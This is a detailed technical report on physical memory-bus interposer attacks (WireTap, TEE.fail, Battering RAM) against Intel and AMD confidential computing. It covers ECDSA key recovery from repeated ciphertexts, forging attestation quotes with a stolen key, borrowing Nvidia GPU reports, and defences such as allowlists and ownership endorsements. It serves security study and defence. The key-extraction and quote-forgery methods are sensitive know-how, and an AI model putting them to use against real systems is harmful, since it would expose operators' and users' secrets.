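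Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail*, a summary of their attack, that Intel increased protected memory from 512 megabytes on client chips to a terabyte on servers. With eight branches per node, the integrity tree would have needed four more levels to cover this increase of about 2,000 times. Intel instead removed the tree from server processors, which use a general memory encryption engine with a separate key for SGX. This engine adds only a small delay to each memory operation.

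With $K$ for the key, $a$ for the address, $P$ for the data and $v$ for the counter, the change is

$$C_{\text{client}} = E_K(a, v, P) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad C_{\text{server}} = E_K(a, P).$$

Without $v$, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. AMD made the same choice for its confidential virtual machines, and *Obelix* (2025) gives the same reason, that a processor can keep fresh values for a small memory but not for gigabytes.

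Intel disclosed the trade-off in a paper by Johnson and colleagues, first published on its website in March 2021, which compares the two designs. The server version keeps every protection against software attackers but loses integrity and replay protection against hardware attackers. According to a note in the paper, the encryption helps against hardware attackers only if they see each ciphertext once, and not "while the system is changing the data". An interposer lets an attacker observe memory while the system is changing it.

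The same paper shows that Intel took physical attackers seriously elsewhere in the machine. The link between two processors in one server also carries enclave data, and Intel gave it encryption with counters, integrity protection and replay protection. The processors at each end of the link can both count the messages. Memory chips can't keep count, so the processor would have to remember a counter for every address, which would again require the tree.

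### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

Someone who records the traffic still can't decrypt it, and can only see when two ciphertexts at the same address are equal, which means the data are equal too. This is enough to work out a value with few possibilities, though not a long random value, which never recurs. If an enclave keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, only two ciphertexts ever appear there, and an attacker who knows the answer in one case can tell which is which.

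A 256-bit signing key is not such a value. But the calculation that uses it handles many small ones on the way. DCAP quotes carry signatures made with ECDSA, a standard scheme based on elliptic curves. The private key is a number $d$, and all arithmetic is modulo a public prime $n$. To sign a message with hash $z$, the signer picks a random one-time number $k$, multiplies a fixed public point on the curve by $k$, and takes $r$ from the coordinates of the result. The second half of the signature is

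$$s = \frac{z + rd}{k} \bmod n.$$

The recipient knows $r$, $s$ and $z$. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, $k$ and $d$, so the signature gives nothing away. Anyone who learns $k$ can rearrange it:

$$d = \frac{sk - z}{r} \bmod n.$$

The same calculation can be done with small numbers. Let $n = 101$, $z = 15$ and $r = 20$, and suppose the signature has $s = 5$. An attacker who learns that $k$ was 50 computes $5 \times 50 - 15 = 235$, which is 33 modulo 101. Dividing by 20 modulo 101 gives the private key, 37. The real $n$ has 256 bits, but the calculation still takes no noticeable time.

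The one-time number $k$ leaks while the signing code multiplies the public point by it. The code first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through $k$ in blocks of a few bits, copying the matching table entry into a working variable for each block. If the blocks are four bits long, the variable holds one of 16 known values at each of 64 steps, and an attacker who can tell the 16 ciphertexts apart can recover all 256 bits. Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to these values. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so a dictionary works only for the location where the code writes the variable. They needed one signature, while the CacheQuote attack of 2018 needed thousands because each gave it only a few bits.

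Cryptographic programmers normally defend against such leaks by writing constant-time code, whose running time and memory accesses do not depend on the secret. That would have stopped CacheQuote, which counted rounds, but it doesn't help here. *Obelix* describes constant-time code as particularly vulnerable. The code always writes the selected value to the same address, so the timing and addresses reveal nothing, but the attacker can compare the series of ciphertexts at that address.

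The attacker can record values only when they travel to the memory chips, but a processor normally keeps recent data in its caches. The attacker therefore also uses control of the operating system to pause the enclave between steps and flush the caches, which sends each value across the wires.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already described a way to read an SGX machine's memory traffic, called Membuster, in the 2020 paper *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Membuster worked on machines with the older, counter-based encryption and did not break it. SGX never encrypted the addresses the processor requests, so the attack could follow which locations a program read without seeing their contents. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that equipment to watch a memory bus cost about $170,000. Companies that built on enclaves had relied on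 figures like that, and often argued that physical attacks were practical only for well-funded laboratories.

In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) removed most of the cost by building an interposer from secondhand electronics for DDR4 memory, the older of the two kinds now common in servers. SecurityWeek put the total under $1,000 and reported that the researchers slowed the memory traffic so they could collect it. They attacked the quoting enclave on a server with a third-generation Xeon processor and recovered its attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel's own verification library then accepted attestation quotes they forged with the key.

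TEE.fail, made public on 28 October 2025, extended the method to DDR5, a newer and faster kind of memory. Most members of both teams came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Chuang and colleagues again spent less than $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons, and old logic analysers that were not designed for DDR5 traffic. Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules, with 16 separate channels, to run SGX or TDX, but the researchers could watch only one channel. They worked out which addresses each channel serves and changed the operating system so that the data they wanted went to the channel they were watching.

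The TEE.fail researchers tested a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD server with the Zen 5 design. The problem also affects other processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the newer Xeon 6.

Accounts disagree on how long TEE.fail takes. Goodin (2025), in the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls it a "three-minute attack". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual that links to both research papers, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap. The longer figures are safer to use, though none of the figures includes the attacker's preparation time. Goodin adds that one version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase and that the attacker needs to connect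 it only once.

The third attack, Battering RAM, alters memory traffic instead of recording it. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it, and KU Leuven put the cost of the interposer below 50 euros. The device redirects requests so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing. All enclaves on a server share one encryption key, so if a hostile enclave reaches another enclave's data through an alias, the processor decrypts the data for it. The old counter tree would have caught this. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel replaced the tree with two checks. A marker bit stored with each line of memory exposes access from outside the enclave region, and a search at startup looks for aliases inside the region. The startup search can't catch a device that begins redirecting later. TDX resists this attack better because it stores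 a 28-bit checksum with the data, where a simple interposer can't replay it. The checksum doesn't protect against WireTap or TEE.fail, because they don't alter the traffic.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
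| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel processors affected | Third-generation Xeon | Third-generation Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors affected | None shown | Servers with SEV | Servers with SEV-SNP, up to Zen 5 |

### One key behind both SGX and TDX

WireTap extracted a server's attestation key, and TEE.fail extracted the key one step above it in the chain, the provisioning certification key (PCK). For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues watched Intel's own enclave sign with the PCK and calculated the key from what they observed.

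With the PCK, the researchers no longer needed a quoting enclave. They generated attestation keys on an ordinary computer, certified them with the stolen PCK, and signed any report they liked. A verifier that follows the chain up to Intel's root finds every signature valid. The only false claim is that the attestation key came from Intel's code inside a processor, which no signature can establish.

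TDX quotes rely on SGX enclaves and the same PCK, so TDX customers depend on SGX even if they have never written or run an enclave themselves. The checksum that protects a TDX machine's memory doesn't prevent forgery, because the attacker doesn't touch that machine's memory. The Ritual essay reports that the researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements and that it passed verification with the status UpToDate. The computer that sends such a quote doesn't need an Intel processor.

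WireTap and TEE.fail leave SGX in a worse position than Foreshadow and SGAxe did, because issuing new keys no longer ends the danger. TCB recovery can still replace a stolen PCK, but an attacker who owns the server can install the update and extract the new key the same day. Intel can also revoke the platform's certificate if someone notices the theft.

The usual warning systems also don't flag these attacks. According to the Ritual essay, the attacks received no CVE, the identifier security teams use to track known vulnerabilities, and a machine's status can't change to OutOfDate because there is no update for it to miss.

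### What the stolen keys opened

The researchers tried their keys on copies or test versions of real services, not on live systems. Most were blockchain services, in which many strangers' computers keep a shared record. Some of these networks are permissionless, meaning that any machine may join. Several networks that handle secrets used attestation to decide whom to admit, and anyone who presented a valid quote received the secrets, wherever the machine was and whoever owned it.

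Secret Network runs contracts on encrypted data inside SGX enclaves, and Chuang and colleagues put the value of its currency at $57 million. All its validators, the machines that process transactions, share one master key called the consensus seed. The WireTap team joined Secret's test network with a forged quote and obtained the seed.

TEE.fail obtained the seed without attacking the quoting enclave or using the stolen PCK, although the PCK would have worked. Each validator's enclave receives the seed in encrypted form and holds a private key to decrypt it. The researchers read that private key from the enclave's memory traffic and used it to decrypt the seed. This second test was meant to show that repairing Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough, because the same weakness exposes any secret that an enclave handles in small pieces.

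For Secret, one accepted forgery or one tapped server was enough to expose everybody's data. According to the Ritual essay, adding operators to such a network makes a calculation they all run more trustworthy, since a single honest operator can notice that the answers differ, but it also adds a place to steal any secret they all hold.

Goodin reports that Secret responded by drawing up a list of known, trusted machines and accepting no new ones. Crust, another of WireTap's targets, also added protections. A list of approved operators keeps out a stranger with a forged quote, but it could not help if someone had already copied the seed, because that person could still read everything encrypted under it. It is unknown whether anyone did, and a thief who recorded traffic on their own server would have left no trace on the network.

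BuilderNet is a group of computers that assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handle millions of dollars each month. Users want their orders kept private until the block is final, because anyone who sees a large purchase in advance can buy first and profit when the price rises, which is called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX virtual machines so that its operators can't see the orders. The researchers set up an instance in a laboratory and showed that an operator with a stolen key could join the network, obtain its configuration secrets, decrypt the private orders and reach the wallet that pays validators. The operator could also frontrun users without being detected.

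Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the attacks "are not applicable" to its service. The tested instance was not in production, and every production operator has to run on an approved cloud, where an outsider can't attach a device to the memory. BuilderNet also checks each machine's network address against a list, so a forged quote alone isn't enough to gain access.

This is a fair defence of BuilderNet as it operates now, but it also supports the researchers' main point, because the protection against a dishonest operator comes from the choice of cloud and the list of addresses, and attestation contributes little. Flashbots acknowledges this when describing its plans to eventually open the network to anyone, and it is working on ways for a machine to prove that it is in an approved data centre.

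The researchers also tested services that run AI software. They used forged TDX quotes to break the guarantees of dstack, a toolkit for running applications in confidential virtual machines. They also used forged quotes to run a chat interface for a language model without any protection while it passed every check, including a graphics processor check for which they supplied a report from another machine.

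### AMD's servers

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, also encrypts memory deterministically. Attackers had exploited this with software alone, because the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, could read their encrypted memory and compare ciphertexts over time. AMD added ciphertext hiding to its Zen 5 server processors, which stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertexts.

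Chuang and colleagues used an interposer, which bypasses the processor's access controls, to record the ciphertexts on the wires of a Zen 5 machine. They extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine, even though its signing code was constant-time.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) names Intel's SGX and TDX as systems that keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. The published AMD result instead concerns keys belonging to the customer's own software. A thief who has those keys may impersonate the customer's service or read its traffic, but can't use them to pass off nonexistent machines as genuine AMD hardware.

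### Who has to keep the attacker away from the machine

Neither manufacturer treated TEE.fail as a flaw to repair. Intel announced that the research "does not change" its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. In an email to Goodin, AMD said that SEV-SNP can help against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them afterwards, but not against someone who taps the wires while the virtual machine is running. Johnson and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction for Intel in 2021.

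Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that full memory protection, with integrity and defence against replay, would add significantly to the cost of buying and running a server, and that the company was still looking for a better balance.

The position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital renting machines from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a remote administrator, and enclaves still protect against all of these. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras. The Ritual essay points out that an interposer attack there would be conspicuous, because the attacker would have to get the equipment past the guards, fit it to a running server and leave with the data.

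Chuang and colleagues identify a gap between how server enclaves were designed and how they are used. Intel and AMD designed them for data centres and left physical security to the operator, but many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. In a permissionless network, the operator may own the server, so the attacker may be the person responsible for its physical security.

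Organisations' public statements contributed to customers' mistake. Goodin found confusing, misleading or false descriptions from several well-known organisations and more than a dozen others. Nvidia claimed that its version protects against cloud providers and "anyone with physical access to the servers". Signal assured users that the server's owners could not reach the keys protecting their contacts. Microsoft's marketing described the protections without mentioning that they exclude physical attacks. Some of these organisations give more accurate accounts elsewhere, and some add their own defences. Meta told Goodin that its system for WhatsApp would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, though it did not dispute that the attack could read secrets from the AMD hardware. HD Moore, a security researcher and the chief executive of runZero, was surprised that Intel and AMD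 would declare that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

The history of SGX helps explain Moore's complaint. Intel first sold SGX for machines whose owners were potential attackers, such as people who wanted to copy a film. The memory encryption in a ten-year-old home PC with SGX protected better against an owner with an interposer than the encryption in a new Xeon server. Intel withdrew the PC version, leaving networks that needed protection from a machine's owner with the server version, which doesn't provide it.

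Much of the disagreement is therefore over disclosure. Intel had published the limits of its server encryption four years earlier, in a technical paper. But an attestation quote doesn't include them, and a relying party gets the same result whether the server is in a guarded data center or on a workbench. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user can't check whether a server stands in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

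Even guarded data centers are vulnerable. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard, and its researchers say that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Goodin suggests that a government could order a cloud company to attack its own customer's enclave, though it isn't clear whether a court could compel that. According to the Ritual essay, this kind of quiet, legal access is more likely than a burglary. That seems right for large clouds but not for a network of machines run by strangers, where each owner already has physical access.

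### What has changed in 2026

Existing processors will stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it can't alter the memory encryption engine through microcode, and they expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, Sakurai likewise concluded that waiting for a robust hardware fix "is not realistic as of 2026".

By contrast, Intel has patched software flaws in the same products. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a five-month joint review of TDX in 2025, in which Google and Intel engineers found five vulnerabilities. Intel fixed them, so relying parties can require the patches.

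Programmers can meanwhile protect some of their own secrets. The processor encrypts memory in 128-bit blocks, and the researchers suggest filling half of each block with a counter that starts from a random value. The same data then never produce the same block twice, which does in software roughly what the old counters did in hardware. Each protected value takes up twice as much memory, and the program has to manage the layout itself. An application can't protect the PCK and the attestation key this way, because Intel writes the enclaves that hold them. Attackers could therefore still forge quotes even if a service protected every secret it handles.

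Most of the effort has gone into keeping untrusted machines out. The WireTap team recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines as trusted nodes. Chuang and colleagues report that several networks have begun to check which cloud a machine belongs to, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure locations.

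## Nvidia GPU attestation: a report borrowed from another machine

One of the services that the TEE.fail researchers fooled was a chat interface for a language model. It required proof about two chips: the server's Intel processor and the graphics processor (GPU) that was supposed to run the model. The researchers forged the processor's quote with a stolen Intel key. For the GPU, they could present a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer, so they didn't need to forge one.

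Large AI models run on GPUs, which SGX and TDX do not protect by themselves. A GPU is a separate device that exchanges data with the processor over PCIe, a standard connection inside the server that the machine's operator can observe. A disk can store encrypted data without reading them, but a GPU needs plaintext to compute. Nvidia built protection for these data into its Hopper data-centre GPUs (the H100 and H200) and kept it in the later Blackwell generation (the B100 and B200).

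### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

Nvidia has published overviews of the design but no full specification. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by recording what Nvidia's drivers exchanged with the GPU on an H100 server and comparing the results with the company's patents.

In confidential mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory as a protected region, and a firewall keeps the host out of it. The host still controls the PCIe connection, so the GPU and the confidential virtual machine need an encrypted channel. During startup, the GPU and Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive 44 separate keys from that secret for different directions and kinds of traffic. The sender encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer that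 the host can read, and the receiver fetches and decrypts it.

Each channel includes a counter in the encryption and increases it with every message. The same data therefore produces a different ciphertext each time, and the receiver rejects replayed messages. Intel's encryption of server memory has no such counters.

Nvidia burns an identity key into each GPU during manufacture and certifies it. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret in its hardware and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware gives a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the report. The report identifies the versions in use and contains 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

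Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier inside the virtual machine checks all this:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
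3. It obtains a report from the GPU and checks the signature.
4. It downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected measurements for the versions in the report, and compares them with the measurements it received.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, in which it accepts work.

The verifier can also send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), an online service that makes the comparison and returns a signed token. Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* labels this method the most secure in its title. The label is partly justified because a compromised machine would find it harder to falsify a result from an outside service than one from its own software. But the service can check only the evidence it receives, which does not show which computer the GPU is in.

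### Why the processor has to vouch for the GPU

A GPU cannot run in confidential mode without a confidential virtual machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of confidential servers, calls the processor "the attestation trust anchor". Intel (2026) says a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own, and the processor's TEE provides the measurements needed to trust it.

The software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's report, often checks it, determines when the GPU is ready, and holds the keys to the encrypted channel. A remote user has to know that this software can be trusted, and only the processor's quote can show that.

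The security company CENSUS worked through this dependence in Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and an H100. Intel's combined check of both chips did not work there at the time, according to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), so the testers chained the two checks by hand. The client sent a nonce to the virtual machine, which generated a key pair and a certificate and returned a TDX quote containing the nonce and a hash of the certificate. After checking the quote, the client opened an encrypted connection, confirmed that the other end was using the same certificate, and asked for the GPU's attestation.

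The virtual machine supplied the nonce for the GPU, ran the GPU check and sent the resulting token to the client. The client could rely on that token because it had already verified the virtual machine's code. If an attacker had forged the TDX quote, the client would have been relying on the attacker to check the attacker's own GPU.

The GPU's report covers the firmware, but CENSUS found that nothing in it establishes that Nvidia's driver is unmodified, even though Nvidia's tokens contain several fields with "driver" in their names. The driver runs in the virtual machine, sets up the encrypted channel and loads some of the GPU's firmware. A malicious driver could interfere with the key agreement while the GPU continued to report correct firmware, so the virtual machine's own measurements have to cover the driver.

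*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the GPU releasing its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, which suggests that the GPU itself checks the chain. Gu and colleagues reconstructed a different sequence on Hopper, in which the GPU and the virtual machine agree on keys before attestation, and the user then decides whether to make the GPU ready. By their account, a GPU will work for any virtual machine that completes the procedure, even a dishonest one.

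### The borrowed report

Chuang and colleagues used their forged TDX quotes on dstack, the toolkit for confidential applications. They tested two programs that relied on it, the chat interface and a host for Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents for writing and running code. They report that both programs ran without any hardware protection and still passed the Nvidia check.

The stolen Intel key let the researchers claim that an approved virtual machine was running on genuine Intel hardware. To show that this imaginary machine had a GPU, they supplied a report from a real GPU elsewhere. Every signature in the GPU report was valid, and the measurements matched Nvidia's lists. The only false claim about the GPU was that it belonged to the virtual machine.

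A nonce proves that a GPU signed the report after the verifier sent its request, but an attacker can forward the request to a distant GPU and return that GPU's report. Goodin describes the borrowed report as coming from a GPU that the attacker runs, while the researchers wrote that "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". Both can be true, since someone who rents a GPU in confidential mode can request its report.

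Nvidia's weakness was that its attestation reports were not bound to a particular virtual machine. The researchers did not read a GPU's protected memory or break the encrypted channel. They also did not extract an Nvidia key, which would have let them forge reports for GPUs that did not exist, so they needed access to a real GPU for each new nonce. Goodin's article attributes the Intel, AMD and Nvidia failures to deterministic memory encryption, but that explains only the Intel and AMD results, because the encryption that leaked was in the processor's memory system.

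That need gives a relying party a small chance of noticing the attack. Intel's sample token lists an identifier for every GPU, so a company that records these could notice the same GPU appearing in several supposed machines. It would not notice an attacker who used each borrowed GPU for only one fake machine.

Intel offers GPU-only attestation as well as the combined kind, but warns that GPU-only attestation is not a complete solution. A relying party that accepted a GPU report alone would not know what software had requested the report, so an attacker could deceive that party with a borrowed one without attacking a processor.

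Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs. But the researchers had forged the TDX attestation. Physical controls would still help by making it harder to steal a processor's key, but *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation does not establish a machine's physical location.

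### What binding would change

To prevent borrowed reports, a GPU would have to sign a statement about which virtual machine it is serving. Its report could include a hash of the virtual machine's public key, taken from the encrypted channel, and the processor's quote could include the same hash. A report borrowed from a GPU serving another customer would then contain that customer's hash, which would not match the one in the quote.

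Binding the two proofs together would not fully defeat an attacker who has a stolen processor key, because both proofs still have to be sound. An attacker who rents a GPU also controls the virtual machine attached to it, and could copy that machine's hash into a forged quote. The attacker would need to control both ends of a working GPU connection, which is harder than obtaining a report, but the user's data would still go to a machine the attacker could read.

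Most of the methods available in 2026 bind in the other direction, with the processor attesting to the GPU. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that places the GPU report in the user-data field of the TDX quote. That field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of the report. If the virtual machine is genuine, a dishonest host cannot swap in a different GPU report afterwards. An attacker who can forge the quote can put a borrowed report inside it, so the method adds no protection in that case. The network also requires later attestation requests to come from the same internet address, which makes relaying harder but does not prove where the GPU is.

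Intel's combined attestation collects separate evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU driver and returns both results in one token. The documentation allows the GPU's server to be "local or remote". The signed token shows that both chips passed their checks, but it doesn't prove that they are connected.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a common format for a combined attestation result, intended to prevent the substitution of components. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the format for Microsoft's Azure cloud. An optional field records whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, with the possible values "true", "false" and "unknown". The format cannot supply evidence that the hardware does not produce. The proposal was still a draft in May 2026, and that version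 was due to expire on 22 November.

The draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after startup and that GPUs do not share confidential data with each other directly. The second assumption is awkward for large AI models, which often do not fit in one GPU's memory and so need several.

With a hardware change called Trusted I/O, the processor's security software would check the GPU's identity and measurements, and the virtual machine would then decide whether to admit the GPU. After that, the GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, and the processor would block devices not assigned to that virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

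Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to support this, but report that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with Nvidia driver version 590. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more planned. Trusted I/O would give an honest virtual machine much better evidence about its GPU. It would not help a relying party that receives a forged quote, because the attacker could claim that the processor had admitted a GPU when no such processor was involved.

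Blackwell did not fix the weakness when it arrived. Goodin lists the B100 and B200 among the affected products, alongside the Hopper chips. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still described the proof as a TDX quote plus a separate GPU report.

### Memory inside the package

The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail worked because a server's memory modules plug into sockets, with the wires exposed. A data-centre GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense connections under protective layers, with a high risk of destroying it. Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model.

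Sources disagree about whether this memory is also encrypted. *C8s* describes confidential mode as extending memory encryption to the GPU, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU runs. Their account is more detailed and fits the rest of the design, which relies on a firewall and the packaging. If they are right, anyone who found a practical way to tap the memory inside the package could read plaintext, whereas the TEE.fail researchers had to infer secrets from repeated ciphertexts.

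Data also travel outside the GPU's package, and the protection there varies:

| Where the data are | Protection | What someone tapping the wires would see |
|---|---|---|
| Processor's memory, under TDX | Encryption without counters | Ciphertexts that repeat when the data repeat |
| PCIe, between processor and GPU | Encryption with counters | Ciphertexts that do not repeat, and some control information |
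| Links between GPUs, Hopper | None | Plaintext |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Encryption | Ciphertexts |

Nvidia acknowledges the missing encryption on Hopper in its release notes for the mode that lets several GPUs serve one virtual machine. Gu and colleagues attribute the omission to performance. An H100 therefore offers the most protection when the model fits on a single GPU.

With a single H100, or with Blackwell GPUs, the processor's memory is the weakest point. Prompts, answers and model weights pass through it on their way to and from the GPU, and it also holds the 44 keys for the channel between the processor and the GPU. TEE.fail demonstrated borrowing a report from another machine, which doesn't require those keys. Recovering them would be a different attack.

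### Dependence on Nvidia's services

Nvidia's reports work more like DCAP quotes than EPID quotes. Anyone with the certificate chain can check the signature, so a relying party does not have to use Nvidia's online verification service.

Verifying GPU evidence still requires current information from Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority normally forwards the evidence to Nvidia's service and issues no token for either the CPU or the GPU if that service is unavailable. Intel also offers a local verifier, which doesn't ask Nvidia for a verdict but still gets the expected measurements and the certificates' revocation status from Nvidia. Customers who do not supply an Nvidia access key get no guarantee that Nvidia's service will be available.

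In Intel's sample token, the certificate for the GPU's report expires in the year 9999, so it will never lapse in practice. The certificates for the expected measurements expire on 17 October 2027 for the GPU's startup firmware and on 8 December 2027 for the driver release. If Nvidia did not renew them, a verifier that enforced the dates would have to reject a GPU whose hardware and firmware had not changed. The same risk arose with Intel's status lists in May 2025.

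### What outsiders can inspect

Intel has kept many details of its processors private, but it published enough about SGX for outsiders to study its attestation process. Researchers compiled their own copies of the quoting enclave to develop CacheQuote and SGAxe. Nvidia has released the source code of its kernel drivers and of nvTrust, its attestation software. But it has not released the source code of the GPU's firmware or of the user-level driver for CUDA, the software that lets programs use the GPU.

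Gu and colleagues read every register in the GPU's main control area from the host. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a value. In confidential mode, the firewall hid almost everything, with 99.78% returning zero, but 1,042 fields still returned data. Nvidia has not documented what most of the GPU's registers are for, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones mattered, and they asked the company to explain them.

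They also examined six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the commands were encrypted, but the pointers to the next command were not. A hostile host could follow the activity and might repeat, skip or reorder commands. Across 4,394 recorded memory transfers, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed fields.

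These leaks are much less serious than Foreshadow, which read an enclave's secrets directly. But the researchers were least able to assess the path that carries users' data and model code, because it runs through the closed CUDA driver. They saw the driver fetch the expected keys and call an encryption library, and had to infer much of the rest. They marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown.

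So far, no one has published an extraction of attestation keys from Nvidia's GPUs, as researchers repeatedly did with SGX. This is only modest evidence that Nvidia's keys are safer, since researchers have had fewer years and less documentation to work with. SGX had been on sale for about three years before Foreshadow extracted the first attestation key from it, and the attackers knew from Intel's published code which enclave held the key and when the enclave loaded it.

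## Proof of who holds the machine: ownership endorsements and Proof of Cloud

A relying party that checks a TDX quote from one of Google's servers learns that the processor is genuine and that the firmware matches a file Google has published, but not that the server belongs to Google. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can download the same file and start a virtual machine with it on a server at home. The resulting attestation looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Since the interposer attacks of 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, a relying party needs to know whether a quote came from Google's data centre or from someone's home.

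A company that rents a server from Google has a contract and knows where its program runs, but the company's own customers do not. *Proof of Cloud* gives the example of a genomics firm or an online bank, whose customers send in confidential data and deal with the program only over the network. They can check its code but not whose building it runs in. Participants in blockchain networks have even less assurance, because they often use pseudonyms and have no contract with anyone.

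Intel attests to what the machine is. The proposed remedies all add a statement about who has it, and they differ in who makes that statement.

### Lists of approved processors

A DCAP quote identifies its platform, so a network can keep a list of the platforms it accepts. The list helps even against forged quotes, because the forger has to steal a key from a listed machine.

Secret Network had let anyone with a valid quote join, but it adopted such a list after the attacks. Under its *Semi-Permissioned Model*, a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud could still join freely, while any other machine needed its machine ID on the list. The network derives this ID from Intel's identifier for the platform. Its newer instructions, in *Allowlist and machine replacement*, drop the Azure exception.

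A newcomer now asks the network's members for a vote. The request needs a deposit of 5,000 SCRT, the network's currency, and voting lasts a week. An expedited vote takes one day but needs a deposit of 12,500 SCRT and two-thirds of the votes instead of half.

Members vote on whether to admit an applicant, but the vote doesn't establish where the applicant's machine is. The application form has fields for a name and a machine ID but none for evidence of location. A member can also replace a listed machine without a new vote, as long as the new machine's quote carries the member's key. A listing is therefore more an endorsement of the operator than of the machine, and an approved operator who turned dishonest could switch to a server on a workbench.

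The identifiers also change more easily than a serial number would. Switching SGX off and on, replacing the processor, and some firmware updates all produce a new machine ID, so the operator has to register the machine again.

According to the Ritual essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond attestation or added them, and none promised to stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Secret Labs responded to TEE.fail by saying that it runs all the servers for its SecretVM and SecretAI services itself, at certified cloud companies.

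Some projects had relied on others to verify attestation for them. Automata's software, which runs on 11 networks, verifies Intel quotes directly on a blockchain. The TEE.fail researchers got a forged quote past it, so every project that admitted machines based only on Automata's check was exposed too. Several Automata users had added their own lists or checks of network addresses.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

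A relying party would learn more from the data center's owner than from a vote among third parties. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a platform belongs to a named owner. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes how POE uses two identifiers, a permanent registration number for each processor and a resettable Platform Instance Identity (PIID) that each server generates when it first starts.

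1. The cloud provider records the permanent numbers of the processors it buys in an inventory.
2. A new server generates its PIID, and Intel signs a manifest that ties the PIID to the processors inside.
3. The provider checks the manifest against its inventory and signs a POE containing the PIID and the owner's name.
4. A virtual machine on that server produces a quote, which automatically includes the PIID. The relying party compares it with the PIID in the POE.

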